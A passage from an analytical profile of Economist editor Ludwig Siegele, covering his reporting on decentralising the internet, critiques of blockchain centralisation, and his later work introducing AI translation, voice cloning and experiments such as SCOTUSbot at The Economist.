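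Feng Xiang, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University, defended this system on grounds of fairness. He argued that if markets controlled AI, a few "data billionaires" would keep the wealth that robots created, while the workers they replaced went without jobs. He said a state that controlled AI could share the gains among everyone.

Siegele doubted that it would work well. AI was changing so fast that a utility in charge of data would almost certainly slow it down, and startups might need data in a form that the national champions did not provide. Even a democratic data utility would give the police direct access to people's information. The blogger David Rosenthal objected that, among the ten largest economies, only Brazil had a more unequal distribution of income than China, which suggests that a state can take control of AI's gains without sharing them.

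China fits Siegele's argument imperfectly. He reported that its internet firms faced lighter commercial regulation and tougher competition than Western ones, and that startups there sometimes competed directly with the dominant companies. In some areas, such as ride-hailing, innovation had been faster. So tight political control does not always stifle new firms. But Alibaba and Tencent made about half of all venture-capital investments in mainland China, which gave them great influence over which startups got money. Siegele objected more strongly on political grounds, writing that for democracy and human rights "a Jeffersonian internet is clearly a safer choice". He had told readers at the start that his sympathies were on that side.

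### The remedies

The most ambitious remedy was to build new services, which promoters called Web 3.0. An online application consists of an interface, code and data. Facebook controls all three, so a user who leaves has to abandon the data. The Economist's *Raiders of the killer dapp* (2018) explains that Web 3.0 would separate the three and let users decide which application could see their information. Most projects kept their records on a blockchain, but not Berners-Lee's Solid, which gives people "pods" for their own data. Many also issued tokens, a kind of digital currency, to pay the people who maintained the system and give users a stake in it.

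Siegele accepted that these services were not ready, so regulators would have to act in the meantime. One option was stricter merger control. Facebook had bought WhatsApp in 2014 with little resistance from competition authorities, and he thought they would probably block such a deal now. Lina Khan, then at the Open Markets Institute, proposed that platforms should also stop competing with the businesses that depend on them, as some railways and banks have to.

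Another option was to make large firms share data with smaller ones. Mayer-Schönberger, whom Siegele had quoted in 2016, argued that innovation would then no longer be concentrated at the top. Europe had just begun a trial of sorts by requiring big banks to give other companies access to transaction data. But The Economist's *The art of the possible* (2018) acknowledges that sharing data carries a risk. Data on tens of millions of Americans had leaked from Facebook because outside apps could see users' networks of friends.

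Siegele cited historical cases as evidence that intervention works. In 1956 AT&T, America's telephone monopoly, agreed to license its past patents free of charge, including those for the transistor, which later helped Intel. IBM began selling software separately from its computers in 1969, and Microsoft promised in the 2000s not to discriminate against rival browsers. Because none of these measures broke up a company, they are stronger evidence for compulsory sharing, which Siegele classed as a more Hamiltonian idea, than for the break-ups that many Jeffersonians wanted.

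He concluded that decentralising the internet again would take ideas from Jeffersonians, Hamiltonians and the academics in between. He thought governments should also create demand for decentralised services, for instance by making large providers offer blockchain-based digital identities. He wanted America to drop laws that punish outsiders for connecting to the tech giants' platforms, and to exempt some tokens from securities rules.

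### Rosenthal's objection

Rosenthal (2018), in *Special Report on Decentralizing the Internet (Updated)*, recommended the report as a well-written overview but thought Siegele had trusted blockchains too much. Rosenthal argued that decentralised systems also have economies of scale. A participant with more machines and cheaper capital can do the same work at a lower cost, so it takes a growing share. If the system attracts enough business to matter, it stops being decentralised.

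Bitcoin was his main example. Its "miners" are computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to the blockchain, and their owners combine them in pools to share the rewards. A group with more than half the computing power can spend the same coins twice. In June 2018 two pools that apparently belonged to one company, Bitmain, together had 41.2% of the power. A third, SlushPool, had 10.6%, for a total of 51.8%.

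The last step needs some care, because the majority combines the shares of two separate operators, who would have to collude. Miners can also leave a pool. Many did in 2014, after a pool called GHash had repeatedly exceeded half the total, because they feared that Bitcoin's price would crash. The figures therefore show concentration rather than control. They are still damaging, since Bitcoin was the model for most other projects and anyone could join it.

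Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to storage. If a network of small computers began taking customers from Amazon's cloud, Amazon could join by running the network's software on its own machines and undercut everyone else. He suspected that many investors in Web 3.0 expected this kind of outcome and hoped to own one of the winners or sell it to a technology giant.

#### What Siegele had already conceded

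In a comment under the post, signed "Ludwig", Siegele joked that this must be the first time anyone had called him not sceptical enough. He objected that Rosenthal had mistaken description for endorsement and quoted selectively. The report had mentioned the practical problems and that most blockchain projects were themselves centralised. He agreed that decentralised applications were hard to build, but did not see why startups should stop trying, since only "a lot of experimentation" could produce a breakthrough.

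He was right on the facts. The Economist had reported that a few firms controlled almost all Bitcoin mining, and that blockchains could process at most about ten transactions a second, while central payment systems handled thousands. It had also reported that 2% of the users of Steemit, a forum that paid people for their posts, held 90% of the tokens that carried voting power.

But Siegele had listed concentration among the problems that Web 3.0 still had to solve, while Rosenthal claimed that Web 3.0's success would cause it. Siegele had used economies of scale to explain Google's rise but did not apply them to Google's would-be replacements. His defence also fits his descriptions better than his recommendations. Making large companies offer blockchain identities, unlike letting startups experiment, assumes that the experiment will work. McKendrick (2018) also took the report as an endorsement,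 summarising it in *Blockchain May Remake the Internet, Once Bugs Are Worked Out* as asserting that blockchain would remake the internet.

Some of the optimism may have come from the people he interviewed. Rosenthal noticed that three of four advocates quoted in the blockchain chapter worked for firms with a financial stake in the technology, much as IBM and HP had supplied evidence for the 2003 survey. Such sources could explain how the systems worked, but they had an incentive to underestimate how long success would take.

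Rosenthal's argument has limits too, as Siegele's history of the internet suggests. Few technologies have succeeded on the scale of the internet's basic protocols, yet no company controls them. The argument is strong for mining and storage, which require a great deal of capital, whereas following a protocol requires little.

Ethereum, the blockchain on which many of the other projects ran, has since replaced mining with proof of stake. As Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* explains, participants lock up some of their currency as collateral, and the software chooses who will check new transactions according to how much each has put in. Anyone who cheats can lose part of the deposit. The change removed the need for energy-hungry mining, but Rosenthal had predicted that it would centralise Ethereum further. The rules alone do not prove him right, because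 centralisation also depends on how widely the currency is held. But they do tie influence to wealth. So do the governance tokens that many blockchain platforms now issue, since anyone with enough money can buy them and the votes they carry.

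## Leading The Economist's use of AI

As senior editor for AI initiatives, Siegele tests and buys the kind of technology he used to report on. "My job is to figure out how to use generative AI in the newsroom," he says in an undated customer story from HeyGen, which makes video translation software.

Two other people speak for the company on AI. Luke Bradley-Jones, president of The Economist since the summer of 2024, explains how it deals with AI firms. Josh Muncke, vice-president of generative AI at the parent company, The Economist Group, talks mostly about products and software. Siegele works on the editorial side. He said he wanted colleagues to find solutions to their own problems instead of having "the AI guy" impose them, according to Tobitt (2024) in *How The Economist is using AI to extend its global reach*.

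### Translating Espresso

On September 3rd 2024 The Economist (2024) announced AI translations into French, German, Mandarin and Spanish for Espresso, its low-priced app of short news items. It also launched translated videos on social media and made the app free for students aged 16 and over. Espresso had just over 20,000 subscribers, against 1.2m for the company as a whole, so it was a fairly safe place to start. Siegele's colleague Moloney later called the app "a great testing ground" (Press Institute of India, 2025).

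The system combines DeepL, a commercial translation service, with The Economist's own software, and no human edits the result. Siegele told Tobitt that the translation was the least complicated part. Espresso changes about 20 times a day, so an editor never has a finished text to check in all four versions. If a mistake was "really embarrassing", he said, staff would take the item down, and the next version, 20 minutes later, would be better. His team was also working on a second process to improve the translations.

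One translation mistakenly referred to Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, as a woman. Siegele did not explain the mistake, but it probably happened because the English word "chancellor" has no gender, while German and French require the translator to choose one, and the feminine form had been correct for the 16 years when Angela Merkel was chancellor.

#### Do his reasons hold up?

The timetable is a weaker reason than it sounds. Twenty updates in four languages make 80 translations a day. If each took 15 minutes to check, the time The Economist's staff need for a short video, the work would take 20 hours a day, though it might take less because an update may change only an item or two. A newsroom of 300 could manage that, but could hardly justify the expense for a cheap app with 20,000 subscribers. The obstacle is therefore cost, which does not rule out checking a sample after publication.

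The paper also cannot rely on taking down embarrassing mistakes, because somebody has to notice them first. Anyone who follows the news can spot the mistake if a translation calls Scholz a woman. But a sentence with a wrong figure or a missing "not" can still read well, and the readers who most need the translation cannot compare it with the English. Bradley-Jones promised students "fact-checked journalism" in the announcement, but nobody checks the translation that a student reads in Mandarin.

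Siegele's best argument for the AI translations in the Espresso app is that some readers already rely on machine translation. He quoted a French reader who did not know English and had been putting The Economist into Google Translate, with bad results. Espresso's translation is easier for such a reader to use and probably better, but The Economist is responsible for its mistakes. Siegele accepted that responsibility for the paper's use of AI in general, saying, "We are still responsible".

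He also thought the quality was "good enough for that type of content". Journalism is hard to translate because so much of it depends on a particular culture, but this affects brief news items less than long articles, which is a sensible reason to treat Espresso differently from the rest of the paper. However, the app also carries four full-length Economist articles a week, and Moloney said that "the whole app" would be translated. If she meant that literally, the exception for Espresso already includes some of the writing he considered hardest to translate.

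Siegele was more careful about The Economist's other products. Extending translation to them was a goal, but he did not want to automate it fully there and did not expect a multi-language Economist "anytime soon". Price was no longer a problem, but the paper first had to find out whether readers were interested and whether it could build a good enough system.

Early readership figures for Espresso do not show how much demand there was for its translations. Talking Biz News reports that free access for students doubled the app's readership in a month and multiplied the number of readers aged 18 to 24 by 12. The translations came out at the same time as the student offer, which would have attracted readers even without them.

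### Videos, voices and labels

The Economist checks the translations of its videos, which last 90 seconds at most, but not those in Espresso. HeyGen's software produces a draft translation of each video, and a native speaker on the staff corrects it. Siegele told HeyGen that other services had translated automatically without letting his team edit the result, which left them "at the mercy of the algorithm".

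Besides the lighter workload, a good reason to be stricter with video is that a mistranslation could make a real journalist appear to say something false in French. The Economist gives HeyGen recordings of its journalists, which the software uses to build "voice clones" that speak the translation in an imitation of each person's voice. It also matches their mouth movements to the speech. Siegele said the clones were not essential but made the quality "much better". Journalists can refuse to have their voices used, and the company promises to delete the stored data of anyone who leaves.

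He had come across HeyGen through a colleague's son, who used it to translate training videos for a team in Eastern Europe. Before that, even one or two trial videos would have cost too much. HeyGen reports on a promotional page that some translations drew hundreds of thousands of views and did better than the English originals. But the headline figure on the same page is only "100,000+" views, and HeyGen counts five new languages but names four. As an advertisement, the page shows at most that a few of the videos did well.

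Readers and viewers see the labels "AI translated" or "AI transformed". The Economist does not list the tools a journalist may have used for brainstorming or fact-checking, because Siegele considers them comparable to a Google search. The distinction makes sense as long as a person takes responsibility for the article, which he said was almost always the case, except for Espresso's translations and podcast transcripts. The comparison with Google is less convincing, because a search engine leads a reporter to a page that somebody wrote, while a chatbot can invent both the claim and its source.

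### "Not good enough yet"

Siegele was generally sceptical of AI, though he made an exception for translation. In September 2024 he said that in many cases "the technology, at least for us, is not good enough" for developing products. The Economist was testing a style bot and fact-checking tools but had not put them into use. He expected to add summaries, chatbots on narrow subjects and versions of articles for different audiences, which he called "the usual stuff". He did not want a general "Economist GPT", which would be difficult to build and which he thought few people wanted.

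That judgment dates from 2024. AI has improved greatly since then, and The Economist uses much more of it, though mostly where readers do not see it. Digiday's *The Economist prepares for a two‑track internet*, from May 2026, describes science editors who build their own tools to search academic journals, pick out relevant papers and assess their credibility. They do this by "vibe coding", or telling an AI system what a program should do and letting it write the code. Muncke said that AI had more than doubled the speed of product development. One small team finished an app for Apple's in-car system five months ahead of plan.

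Some ideas did not work. The company paused an attempt to turn its 300-page style guide into an automatic copy checker, apparently developed from the style bot Siegele had mentioned. It also paused AI companions for live events, which testers found more distracting than helpful.

Muncke ruled out one use altogether: "Nobody wants to read an AI-written Economist". Her objection differs from Siegele's, because better models can solve a quality problem but can do little about readers who want a human author. In the same month, Siegele's colleague Andrew Palmer, another senior editor, talked about testing AI in editing and publishing with human oversight, according to Me, Myself, and AI's *A Need for Nuance* (2026). So publishing text that no person has read, the exception made in 2024, had not become the general rule.

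### The AI Lab

Siegele gave his longest known interview about the job to Nikita Roy, who published it on her podcast, Newsroom Robots, on September 23rd 2025. The 41-minute interview shows that he still held the post then. Newsroom Robots' *Inside The Economist's AI Playbook* summarises it in Roy's words, so this section relies on her account of the views he expressed in it.

The Economist had set up an AI Lab, a small group that works like a startup inside the company and can try out bold ideas quickly. Its task is to work out how The Economist could keep its identity years from now, when software may do much of the work between reporting a story and delivering it. By May 2026 Muncke oversaw the lab and was hiring for five more jobs in it. Digiday does not mention Siegele.

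The Economist also works with deepset, a software firm, to build and test prototypes quickly, according to *AI in Media &amp; Publishing*, deepset's invitation to an online seminar with Siegele and Muncke. The aim is to have one central platform for experiments, so that each new one does not have to start from scratch. The invitation advertises "real-world examples" but gives no results.

#### The Supreme Court bot

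Siegele discussed several experiments with Roy, including SCOTUSbot, which predicts how America's Supreme Court will rule. None of the accounts of the bot credits him with building it. Smith describes the method in *No judicial drones*, drawing on an Economist article of June 2025. The Economist gave an AI model the legal briefs and oral arguments in a case and ran it ten times. The model produced vote counts, explanations and mock majority opinions.

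Repeating the run shows how consistent the model's answers are. If nine runs out of ten favour the same side, the prediction is at least stable. But every run uses the same model and documents, so they can all make the same mistake, and a 9-1 split does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

The bot sometimes analysed the wrong case, and once, when it had no transcript of the oral arguments, it became "unhinged". It predicted a 6-3 ideological split that did not happen, although the justices it had expected to dissent did write separate opinions. It also concluded with confidence that Donald Trump should have lost his 2024 case on presidential immunity by 7-2 or 9-0, but he won 6-3. That error suggests that the bot was working from the legal arguments and not just repeating the news.

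Smith writes that the bot is often right but doesn't give its accuracy rate. A useful comparison is a 2017 study in which a much older kind of program correctly predicted 70.2% of the court's decisions over two centuries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. A language model that reads the briefs should comfortably beat that rate.

The Economist then arranged a better test. In the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, Good Judgment Open invited people to compete with the models on cases the court had not yet decided, so neither side could know the answers. In spring 2026 the bot predicted that Trump would lose his case against birthright citizenship. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, speaking about AI predictions in general, said they showed that the court was "way too predictable".

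#### Getting colleagues to use it

According to Roy's summary, the tools that changed the newsroom most were more ordinary: translation, research and NotebookLM, a Google program that answers questions about documents the user gives it. Getting people to use such tools was harder than building them. The interview covers early fear of ChatGPT in the newsroom and the barriers that remained. Siegele told HeyGen, "Everyone has access, but it's hard to change workflows." He had reported much the same problem at other companies in 2020.

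Siegele chose to start with tools whose results are obvious. He found it "jaw-dropping" to see one of the paper's editors speak fluent French for the first time, and thought such demonstrations persuaded journalists to take AI seriously. By 2026 Muncke was saying that "now everyone is a builder", which is close to Siegele's earlier wish for colleagues to solve their own problems. The claim was an exaggeration, since Digiday describes part of Muncke's job as spreading the skills beyond a handful of enthusiasts.

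#### What is left for the journalist

Siegele also told Roy that journalism's next phase may require rethinking the journalist's role. His comment in the customer story that "the future of journalism is liquid" may explain what he meant. In that future, a journalist writes an article, software turns it into video and audio, and the audience chooses the format. The translated videos are an early example. His team has gone further with explainers for a series on liberalism, in which AI animates pictures of historical thinkers and provides the narration.

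Bradley-Jones emphasises something rather different. He told The Rebooting, a media podcast, in autumn 2025 that The Economist stood out for "human-crafted, artisanal journalism", and compared it to top fashion brands that care about how things are made. The two ideas are compatible if people do the reporting and arguing and software only changes the format. They start to conflict when changing the format means deciding what to leave out, as in a 90-second version of a long article, because that takes the kind of judgment that Bradley-Jones says customers pay for.

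### Licensing and scraping

Siegele and Roy spent about three and a half minutes discussing scraping (the automatic copying of websites by AI firms and others) and how publishers will earn money. Her notes list the topic but not his answers. Bradley-Jones gave the reasons for the company's policy, and Siegele may not share all of them.

*Economist president Luke Bradley-Jones on building a moat to defend against AI* (Ponsford, 2025) reported that, by April 2025, The Economist had signed no licensing deals with AI firms and joined no lawsuits against them. Bradley-Jones explained this approach more fully that September in *Why The Economist isn’t doing AI deals but has launched on Substack* (Tobitt, 2025). He regarded chatbots as rival publishers, meant to keep users rather than send them to other sites, and asked why a publisher would license its content to them "in any meaningful volume".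 A lawsuit would be expensive for a fairly small company, so he preferred to start by blocking scrapers, with help from the internet firm Cloudflare, and monitoring AI visitors through a service called Tollbit. The Economist could decide later, from a stronger position, whether to make deals or sue.

Many publishers chose differently. The Guardian, The Washington Post and News Corp, for example, all made deals with OpenAI. The Economist can hold out because it earns most of its money from subscriptions and never got much of its traffic from Google. Bradley-Jones was planning for search traffic to fall towards zero.

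Blocking scrapers protects only what they have not yet copied, and a chatbot can also pick up The Economist's arguments from other publications that discuss them. Refusing a licence therefore keeps subscribers only if they want the articles themselves rather than a summary, and Bradley-Jones is betting that they do.

The company does work with AI firms when it can control the terms. It turned The World Ahead, its annual set of forecasts, into a "featured notebook" for Google's NotebookLM, which carries The Economist's name and answers users' questions. One publication a year is presumably not a "meaningful volume". Anthropic's chatbot Claude was the launch sponsor of Insider, the video show that Bradley-Jones described as a defence against AI-generated content.

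By May 2026 the company was also rewriting some pages as plain-text questions and answers for AI agents, programs that search and act for a user. Digiday reports that the first experiments covered marketing and sales material outside the paywall, because business customers increasingly begin their search with a chatbot. Muncke said the company still had to think about which parts of its journalism to include.

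### AI safety and regulation

English-language searches found no signed article, talk or interview in which Siegele discusses AI safety or alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), and nothing from his time in the AI post on how governments should regulate AI. He may have spoken about these subjects in German. Berlin Science Week lists him as a speaker in 2024 but does not name his topic.

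His special reports of 2018 and 2020 come closest to discussing AI risk, but they are about the power and money of the companies that own AI, not systems that escape their owners' control. His job title is not evidence that he wrote any of The Economist's unsigned articles on AI risk.
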